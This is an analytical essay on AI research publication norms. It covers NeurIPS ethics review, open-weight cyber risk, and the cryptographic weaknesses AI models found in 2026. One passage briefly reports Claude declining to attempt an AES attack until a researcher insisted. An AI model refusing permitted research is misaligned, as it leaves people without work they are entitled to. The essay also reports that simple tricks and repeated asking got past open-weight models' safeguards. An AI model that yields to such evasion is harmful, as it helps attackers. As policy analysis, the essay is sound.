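The organisers would say that much of this criticism misunderstands the purpose of the reviews. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" and said they wanted to prompt reflection. They therefore sent ethics reviewers even papers that would be rejected anyway, since the authors might use the advice in their next project. Authors replied to 31% of the ethics reviews, and some made significant improvements to their papers.

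The reviews may have had more influence outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started ethics reviews of their own and cited NeurIPS as an impetus. An employer or university can review a project before the work begins, when the plan can still be changed, whereas a conference reviews only the finished paper.

It is harder to tell whether researchers now choose different projects, as Hecht hoped. He told Quartz that people who repeatedly had to describe the negative effects of their work would probably start to make different decisions. Shevlane didn't try to measure this. NeurIPS was encouraged that the share of papers flagged in the dataset track fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. But reviewers flagged almost the same number of papers in both years while submissions more than doubled, so they may have become less inclined to flag.

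### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. Authors had asked for clearer guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these subjects, so in 2021 the organisers introduced a checklist. It asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society, and also covered matters such as whether others could reproduce the results.

The checklist is still compulsory. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to consider negative effects but doesn't require a separate section on them. Any discussion in the main text counts toward the nine-page limit, which leaves less room for the results. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" to some checklist questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

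NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) notes that the conference has also had a Code of Ethics since April 2023. The code comes closer to a rule about dangerous research than the impact statements did. NeurIPS does not accept work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct. But authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and the code doesn't explain what to do when sharing that information would be dangerous.

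Ethics reviewers can advise but can't reject a paper, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases. When recruiting reviewers for this year's conference, NeurIPS (2026) repeated that ethics review is not "a disciplinary or punitive process" and said it had invited authors to revise and resubmit after past rejections. Authors can still post a rejected paper online.

The main natural language processing conferences are similarly relaxed. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* say that an ethics section is optional and that many reviewers wrongly flag papers for leaving it out.

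### The Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, tried to set expectations for the whole field. Its 2021 white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, made six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and make it normal to discuss them. People who run laboratories should look for harmful consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who find them. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review and set up a separate process for assessing risky papers.

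The Partnership also described ways to publish cautiously. A laboratory could wait until it had a defence ready, or announce a release date to give others time to prepare. It could also hold a result back until another group was about to publish something similar. For difficult decisions, the Partnership suggested a pool of outside experts who would sign confidentiality agreements. Their review would have resembled the voluntary review that cryptographers tried with the NSA, but without a government agency in charge.

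It described how withholding research could go wrong. A researcher who held back a discovery might lose the credit, because machine learning had no way to register a finding without publishing it. (Breit had offered physicists a way to do this in 1940.) A company might also keep its methods secret to protect its business and call this responsible publication.

The recommendations were voluntary, and it's difficult to find an organisation that changed its rules because of them. NeurIPS already had a separate ethics review when the white paper came out. The reviews at Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford resemble what the Partnership wanted from research leaders, but Luccioni and colleagues credit NeurIPS for those reviews.

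### What researchers said they wanted

The best survey evidence on publication comes from Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Of these, 524 answered at least part of the survey.

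In one survey, 59% of respondents agreed that institutions that do machine learning research should review work before publication if it might cause harm (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). This is weaker evidence of support for restraint than it appears, because the question described the review as a serious and informed discussion of the ethics of publishing. The question didn't cover who should be able to stop a paper, and some of the 59% might well have opposed giving anyone that power.

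In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Support for compulsory sharing was also weaker for code and training data than for methods and results. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry. A rule that restricted only weights would therefore have gone against fewer people's convictions than a rule that restricted papers.

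Only 17% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who did were more likely than the rest to work in universities and had somewhat less influential publication records. The survey is also seven years old. It predates NeurIPS's impact statements, ChatGPT, and the first model to find thousands of software flaws. A new survey could find more support for restriction, because researchers may have become more cautious and because many more of them now work for companies that profit from secrecy.

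### Limits on the number of papers

In 2026 some gatekeepers restricted what researchers could submit because of the volume and quality of papers, not because the research was dangerous. This pressure had been building for years. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) described growth that had fundamentally changed how the conference worked.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions still rose in the cap's first month, to 42,152, a record at the time.

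STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, adopted stricter rules for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. By November the conference had listed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at recent meetings.

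Neither limit would stop a dangerous paper. Someone who discovers a new way to attack computers can post it on arXiv as one of their two papers that month, and STOC's rules would make the submission public before the reviewers decided on it. But arXiv's cap shows that an organisation can quickly impose a rule on a whole field if the rule is easy to apply. Moderators can count an author's papers without predicting how they will be used, whereas the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS often couldn't agree on whether a paper had a problem.

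## When does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

NeurIPS's ethics reviewers often disagreed about the same paper, partly because they had no agreed way to judge whether publishing it would do harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed judging this by whether publication helps people who want to misuse a result more than it helps people trying to stop them. They don't count the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a result that mainly helps attackers might still be worth publishing.

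### What each side gains

A paper gives attackers little help if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from other attackers. It also helps them only if they can use what they learn. Someone with no training can run published code that breaks into a computer, but someone who learns how to enrich uranium still needs a factory. Some defensive research can help attackers too, because a detector's design can show how to evade it.

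Publication is most helpful to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not skilled enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what is published. A new idea mainly helps strong laboratories that had nearly found it. Code helps weaker programmers, because experts can rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

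Defenders may also already know about the danger a paper describes. A warning is worth little if a technology has only one obvious misuse, but it can be very valuable if the system has many hidden weaknesses. For the warning to help, somebody has to work on a fix, a good fix has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk. That last step is easier for a company repairing its own website, which it can do in one place, than for a new kind of lock that has to be installed in every door.

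### What AI researchers borrowed from software security

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a bug usually tells the software's maker before telling the public. OpenAI's critics also made comparisons with computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and defenders therefore needed access, as in security research. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

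The arguments for publishing usually hold for software flaws. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Secrecy also offers less protection, because attackers can find bugs on their own more easily than they can make scientific discoveries.

Even for locks, the arguments for publishing flaws are weaker than they are for software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and fully effective remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing flaws was normal in computer security.

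AI misuse often exploits people's habits, which are hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. A program might detect the fake, but using it could mean monitoring private calls and interrupting some genuine ones. Attackers can also test their fakes against a detector and keep those it misses. When the Grover team discarded the fake articles its detector recognised, the rest were harder to catch until the detector had trained on many of them.

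The table applies the factors to three cases. Some of the entries are rough judgements that go beyond what Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.

| | Software bug | Method for making a pathogen | Text generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Rarely, without expert help | Some governments would, but most swindlers wouldn't |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if they have working code | Only with laboratory skills and materials | Easily, if they have the weights |
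| Do defenders learn from it? | Yes, they learn what to repair | Sometimes, if it helps with vaccines or surveillance | A little, mainly about detection |
| Is there a fix? | Usually | For some diseases, though HIV still has no vaccine | Only partial ones |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Days or weeks, if software updates itself | Months or years | Slowly, as people change their habits |

For pathogens, whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders varies a lot between diseases, and experts can disagree about a single disease. The biosecurity board split over H5N1 partly because its members disagreed about whether health officials could use the results in time. For text generators, the defenders include companies such as Facebook, whose researchers could probably discover most of the methods themselves, so they learn less from a paper than a small group of scammers would.

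Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from general properties of the field and didn't measure any misuse. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, offers some evidence against their conclusion. AI that helps criminals deceive people has been widely available for several years, he writes, but attackers haven't completely changed how they work.

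The comparison with software also fits better than it did before 2020, because one of the main worries is now AI that finds bugs, which programmers can patch. But releasing a model's weights gives people a tool for finding thousands of bugs, each of which somebody has to fix, whereas a bug report reveals only one.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers with a risky result sometimes argue that withholding it would achieve nothing because another group will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this argument out of the decision and ask what they would want the whole field to do. They do count the chance that attackers will discover the result themselves, because attackers will ignore any rule the field adopts, while other researchers might follow it. If six groups have the same result and each publishes because the other five might, the result comes out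 even if all six would have preferred to keep it private.

A publication rule that suits a whole field can be a poor guide for one group whose rivals won't follow it. After Joliot published his neutron measurements in 1939, physicists elsewhere had nothing to gain by withholding theirs. Whittlestone and Ovadya argue that even when a rival is about to publish, a short delay can help if somebody uses it to prepare defences. If nobody does, the rival's plans are a fairly good excuse for publishing.

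Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that a paper adds little to what is already in print. Their position seems too strict, because nobody can withdraw the earlier papers and attackers can still read them.

Companies that release weights often rely on exactly this argument, under the name of "marginal risk". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out rules drafted by the safety organisation Concordia AI with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They advise developers to compare a model with what people can already get. If it only repeats abilities that are cheap and easy to find, it adds little risk. But they acknowledge that small increases can build up over many releases. If each of ten releases made attacks 5% more common (an invented figure), the total increase would be

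1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 63%

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, show how publishing can favor attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical problems in biology laboratories. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss added little to what anyone could already download. Yet the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Each company could truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together the releases made this knowledge available to anyone with enough computing power.

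### How long does a flaw stay open?

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that takes 18 months to repair everywhere, and a hostile rival would find it independently in three months. These numbers are purely illustrative. The period in which attackers know about the flaw and can still use it is

exposure = delay before repairs begin + repair time − time until attackers know

| Choice | Attackers know | Repairs finish | Exposure |
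| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish at once | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 months |
| Keep it secret and start repairs at once | Month 3 | Month 18 | 15 months |
| Keep it secret and start repairs six months late | Month 3 | Month 24 | 21 months |

Secrecy shortens the exposure here only if it delays the repairs by less than the three months the rival needs. This would hold even if the repairs took five years. Publication could also shorten the exposure by attracting more people to the repair work. If it cut the repair time from 18 months to 12, the exposure would be shorter than under even the best form of secrecy.

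The calculation leaves out the number of attackers. After publication, 50 groups might use the flaw for 18 months, or 900 group-months of attacks. With secrecy and late repairs, two groups might use it for 21 months, or 42 group-months. By that measure, secrecy does far less harm even though the exposure lasts longer, unless one of the two groups is an intelligence agency that can do more damage than all the others. The calculation also leaves out that defenders may repair the most important systems first, and that users could take precautions if they knew about the flaw. Nobody knows how soon a rival will find the flaw.

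Security researchers choose something like the second row when they warn a software company privately. This is possible only if there is somebody to warn. There was for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, but not for fake news from GPT-2. Some repairs also take much longer than a software update, which made the choice harder when AI systems found weaknesses in encryption in 2026.

### Scrutiny, safety research and power

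The case for openness depends on its long-term effects as well as on whether it helps attackers or defenders. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that outsiders may be especially useful for safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. A program that can't translate French fails as soon as somebody tries it, but a dangerous fault may not appear until much later. Outsiders may also care more about safety than a company that wants to sell the product. Bostrom considers openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else.

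Some research requires access to a model's weights, the numbers inside it. Researchers who want to know why a model gives an answer may need to examine or change these numbers, which they usually can't do through an API. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open weights in part of its own safety research. Developers can also adapt an open-weight model to a language that the large companies neglect.

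Another argument for openness is that secrecy gives a few companies and governments too much control. When Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom agrees that openness makes it harder for a small group to seize all the benefits, but he sees two problems with relying on it for safety. If a technology favours attack over defence, each additional owner might use it to attack. And if everyone builds on the same published design, all their systems may have the same fault.

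*Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* summarises a 1989 essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secrecy eventually harms a country more than it helps, even in military technology. But Kantrowitz defined openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. His argument therefore supports publishing the rules for reviewing AI models, which the White House has kept secret, more clearly than it supports publishing model weights.

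### Does openness speed up the race?

Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it narrows the gap between competitors. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, and more of them can build systems close to the best. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe but is only two months ahead. It can do the safety work only by giving up its lead, perhaps to a less careful company. The same is true of adding a safety measure that makes the system slower. With more competitors, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without doing the safety work.

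Bostrom thinks openness does less harm while very advanced AI is still far away, because early results will have spread anyway by the time they matter most. A laboratory could therefore start out open and close later, much as OpenAI did, but a laboratory that can close whenever it likes hasn't really committed to sharing the benefits.

Recent tests suggest that the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made the same comparison. In AISI's simulated attack on a company's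 network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from the previous November.

The lag is probably longer on the hardest work. In August the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

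A company that paused for six months could thus lose most of its lead over the open-weight developers, at least among public models. But those developers may not be the competitors it worries about most. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the danger comes from the leading laboratories' internal models, which are far ahead, and that other developers lack the computing power to catch up. The writer works for a company that runs open-weight models for customers, and so has an interest in that conclusion. Still, Bostrom's argument is about what helps a competitor build a better system, and a laboratory near the front would probably find a new training method more useful than the weights of a weaker model.

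### The release of GLM-5.3

Attackers can use a released model immediately, whereas Bostrom's argument is about the future. The model's maker can't recall it, and improved safeguards reach only people who choose to download the new version. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. They think it works better to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the developers of Evo 2 did, though a user can still give such a model the missing information.

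In August 2026 Z.ai applied some of this caution to GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and selected security partners tested the model first. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, not only the partners of a few closed companies. Z.ai also screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, but it can't do either when other people run the model on their own computers.

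Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple tricks got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reasons to publish an unflattering comparison, but AISI had also found that the safeguards on earlier open-weight models did little to hinder its testers, who simply asked again when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task.

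Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders less than six months before GLM-5.3 came out, and in that time they found more than 10,000 flaws. Any flaw they repaired before attackers had a comparable model could have zero exposure in the calculation above. The release of GLM-5.3 made it more urgent to repair the others they had found.

Restricting models can also hinder defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, because closed models had failed to help with its defence. The letter also describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged its writer's request for a security scan. Safeguards often can't distinguish people who want to repair a flaw from those who want to exploit it. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing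 power and can check their software before they release it. He thinks the outcome depends on which side adopts the new tools faster.

Nathan Lambert, who follows and defends open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, since there was little public evidence of serious harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may understate the cost and hard work ahead. He also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it with Firefox, though an attacker would still have had to get people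 to visit the site.

October's wave of newly discovered flaws is weaker evidence about open weights than its timing suggests. According to The Next Web, researchers found the PHP flaws with closed models from OpenAI and Google and reported them so that programmers could fix them. A count of newly discovered flaws includes those that defenders found first, so it can rise while software is becoming safer. It would be more useful to know how many flaws attackers exploited before a fix was available, and whether they used an open-weight model to find them.

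## What happened when AI systems found weaknesses in encryption?

A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks, but replacing an encryption method across the internet takes years. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks on two encryption methods and explained how its model had found them. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption that people actually use. They told the US government and withheld their methods. According to several news reports, they and Google also stopped looking for more weaknesses at the NSA's request.

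### The attacks Anthropic published in July

One of the July attacks was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. A signature lets a browser check that a website or a software update comes from whoever claims to have sent it. Most signatures in use today would fail against a large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer can. Nobody has built one big enough. In 2022 NIST, which sets American encryption standards, asked for more "post-quantum" signature schemes, designed to resist such a machine. HAWK was a candidate that had lasted through two years of expert review.

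HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker has to work out how somebody has rotated a grid. Mathematicians already knew that this would be easier for an attacker who could find a hidden symmetry, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. They didn't know whether anyone could find a useful one in HAWK's grid, and Claude Mythos Preview did. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the cost of recovering a secret key from the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The saving is

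2⁶⁴ ÷ 2³⁸ = 2²⁶ ≈ 67 million

so an attacker needs only one step for every 67 million before. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by doubling the size of the keys, but that would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

The other attack was on a shortened version of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for messages between people who share a key. AES-128 scrambles a message in 10 rounds, and this attack was on a version with seven. Cryptographers often attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The best earlier attack of its type looked up results in an enormous table and had to try 256 possible values at one stage. Claude devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer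 to compute, but with some other improvements the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

The attack is still impractical because the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second. It would also break only seven of the cipher's ten rounds. HAWK was a proposal that nobody had deployed, so neither attack put any system in use at risk.

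Each attack cost about $100,000 in computing. The HAWK work took about 60 hours, and the person supervising it knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices. Claude refused to try AES, writing that there was nothing easy left to find, until a researcher insisted on something worth publishing. The work then took about a week. Two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES attack was right, because nobody can run it. Attacks that can be run are much easier to check. Claude also broke 13 of the 24 rounds of a lightweight cipher called LEA, using a desktop computer for less than an hour, and anyone can test that kind of attack on a random key.

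Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and gave advance copies of its findings to the US government and some companies. On 28 July it published both papers, demonstration code for HAWK, the researcher's prompts with their original typos, and the model's written reasoning at the key step of the AES work. With academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and Berlin, it also released a set of tests that measure how well a model breaks ciphers. This was unusually open for a company that generally doesn't publish ways to make models more capable. Anthropic ended its post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects.

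### The findings the companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) described the later findings in a joint statement on 5 December. They said that researchers at each company, working independently, had been testing unreleased models when they discovered weaknesses in part of the encryption that internet traffic relies on. The mathematics itself is at fault, so the weaknesses have always been there. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

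Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected systems. The advice to move to post-quantum standards suggests that the problem lies in the older public-key systems those standards will replace, which include RSA. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that nobody had broken RSA-2048, the common version with a 2,048-bit key. VandeHei describes the companies' progress in stronger terms than they did, writing that they haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That is compatible with "no immediate threat", since the computing power needed might be enormous, but it sounds much more alarming.

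The NSA's guidance may offer some clues. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods. Websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use some of these methods widely. The agency didn't say that anyone had weakened them, and it suggested that RSA with a longer 3,072-bit key could serve as a stopgap. Google also announced plans to drop part of Chrome's trust in ECDSA P-256, an older signature method. But Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that some former government experts thought the moves were more about preparing for an uncertain future than about a current break.

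Many people confused the withheld findings with a result that Anthropic published on 30 November. Unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack, for a quantum computer, on the structured lattices behind two of the new post-quantum standards. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) explains that a new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. NIST (2026) assessed the result and said it remained confident in its standards. While rumours were spreading on 30 November, Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, pointed out that a result worth publishing, even a sensational one, is very different from a result that breaks real traffic. Cryptographers expect breakthroughs and leave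 a margin for them.

The withheld findings seem to have been more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Moving this quickly is expensive, and both companies know what the weaknesses are, so their decision is probably better evidence of the urgency than the wording of the official statements.

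Most organisations will take longer. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for parts of their most important systems. Some devices have encryption built into the hardware and may need replacing. NSA (2026) also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital takes three years to switch and its patients' records must stay private for 20. A record that it sends just before the switch needs the old encryption to hold for

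3 + 20 = 23 years

from now. The switch protects later messages but does nothing for the ones that somebody has already copied.

### From private talks to a public warning

According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The table lists the main events that followed the July papers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
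| October | Anthropic pauses its AI cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google brings its own work almost to a standstill | Two unnamed sources |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes its lattice result | Published papers |
| 30 November | *The Information* reports that OpenAI has recently paused | News report |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to post-quantum encryption | Public statement |
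| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement | Public statement |
| 6 December | Axios reports the private talks, and Reuters reports that the NSA is weighing formal-sounding restrictions | Mostly unnamed sources |

The warning of 2 December surprised some cryptographers. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti of Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, but that the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,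 publicly supported the call to move faster.

The companies and the government have both said on the record that the companies found something, reported it and withheld the details. The joint statement also mentions "close consultation on what to disclose and when", which means officials had some part in deciding what the public would learn.

The evidence for the pauses is weaker. *The New York Times*, Axios and Reuters all reported that the NSA had asked for them, but they may have relied on the same sources, since reporters in Washington often talk to the same people. The dates are also vague. According to Faisal, the *Times* dated the request to "recent weeks", while one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that nobody had reported Google's pause before Reuters did. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not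 answer Reuters' questions, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

Sam Altman came closest to confirming this. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he said that how companies do such sensitive work, and "who sees what when", is a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make". His wording suggests that the government had already made some decision about the work.

All the reports describe a request, and no one has published an order, directive or letter citing a law. However, after the export controls on Anthropic in June, a company might not have dared to refuse.

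### What the NSA was considering

Geo News, in the Reuters story, describes three proposals that the NSA had already shared with AI companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far their commercial customers could use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.

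Reuters couldn't establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements, how it would impose them, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of models, gives the NSA no power over research.

The companies were already doing part of this. In their joint statement, they said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also block honest cryptographers, although the wording would probably still allow them to test a proposal like HAWK before anyone uses it, when testing is most useful.

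Letting the NSA see papers before publication would resemble the voluntary review that academic cryptographers tried in the 1980s. The NSA would find the papers much more easily now, because the work is concentrated in a few companies.

Clearances would be the largest change, because researchers would need them even to do mathematics that belongs to a private company. The government could achieve some of this without a new law if the companies cooperated. Faisal relays a report in *The New York Times* that the NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. If the NSA shared its secrets with that team or hired it under contract, officials could classify much more of the team's work.

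### Who should decide?

Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government has a strong interest in it. His argument therefore doesn't apply to the rest of AI research, and he presumably wouldn't want it to. It is in some tension with the joint statement his company had just signed, which quoted a cryptographer's warning against slowing research.

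That cryptographer was Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomed closer coordination between the companies, security agencies and researchers. She agreed that people who find a threat to systems in use should disclose it carefully, especially when others need time to respond. But she distinguished careful disclosure from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can contain mathematics within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, though other cryptographers make the same argument. Her article isn't a reply to the clearance proposal,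 which Reuters reported two days after she wrote it.

The July results support her. Claude found HAWK's weakness while HAWK was still a proposal, and a pause in June might have left the flaw for somebody to find after NIST had approved the scheme. When a cipher is already in use, the same research helps attackers as well as warning users, and the warning helps only if people can replace the cipher in time. But without the research, they would not know which older systems to replace first. NIST said it was urgent to re-evaluate earlier projections in light of what AI tools can do, in the same week that reporters learned the leading AI companies had stopped this kind of work.

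Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. He is very likely right over the long run, but even a temporary monopoly would help if organisations used the time to change their encryption.

Secrecy may gain little time. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would find the same weakness 90 days later, and most organisations need three years to switch to different encryption. If the American companies publish at once, attackers have about 36 months to use the weakness. If the companies say nothing and everyone starts to switch at once, attackers have about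 33 months. These figures are rough, because the gap in code-breaking may differ from the gap on general tests, and a rival also needs some luck to make a particular discovery. Even if secrecy hardly shortened the period, fewer attackers would have the method.

But that is an argument for withholding results, which the companies were already doing. A case for stopping the research could rest on the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, though he adds that the companies are responsible for their own security. Stopping the research would leave fewer results to steal. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while the companies improve their security, but a poor one for a long pause, because a Chinese laboratory could eventually make the discovery itself.

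Restrictions could also drive away people who are good at finding these weaknesses. American AI companies employ experts in many countries, but clearances normally go to US citizens. Under the NSA's proposals, the companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. For example, a mathematician in London who guided a model to a new attack could lose access to her own notes. She could then take what she remembered to a job elsewhere, where the NSA would have less influence over her.

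By 7 December the disagreement was public. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that major companies and independent experts insisted that controls on research would harm national security. VandeHei, by contrast, thought the government and the companies had acted sensibly. These views partly concern different things, because the companies welcomed the public warning but were much less happy about the restrictions.

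### Why officials intervened this time

The government hadn't stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-2 or Google DeepMind from publishing AlphaFold 3. It also let Anthropic publish other cryptography research. Officials saw the July papers and the November lattice result before they were published, so the subject alone doesn't explain what happened in the autumn.

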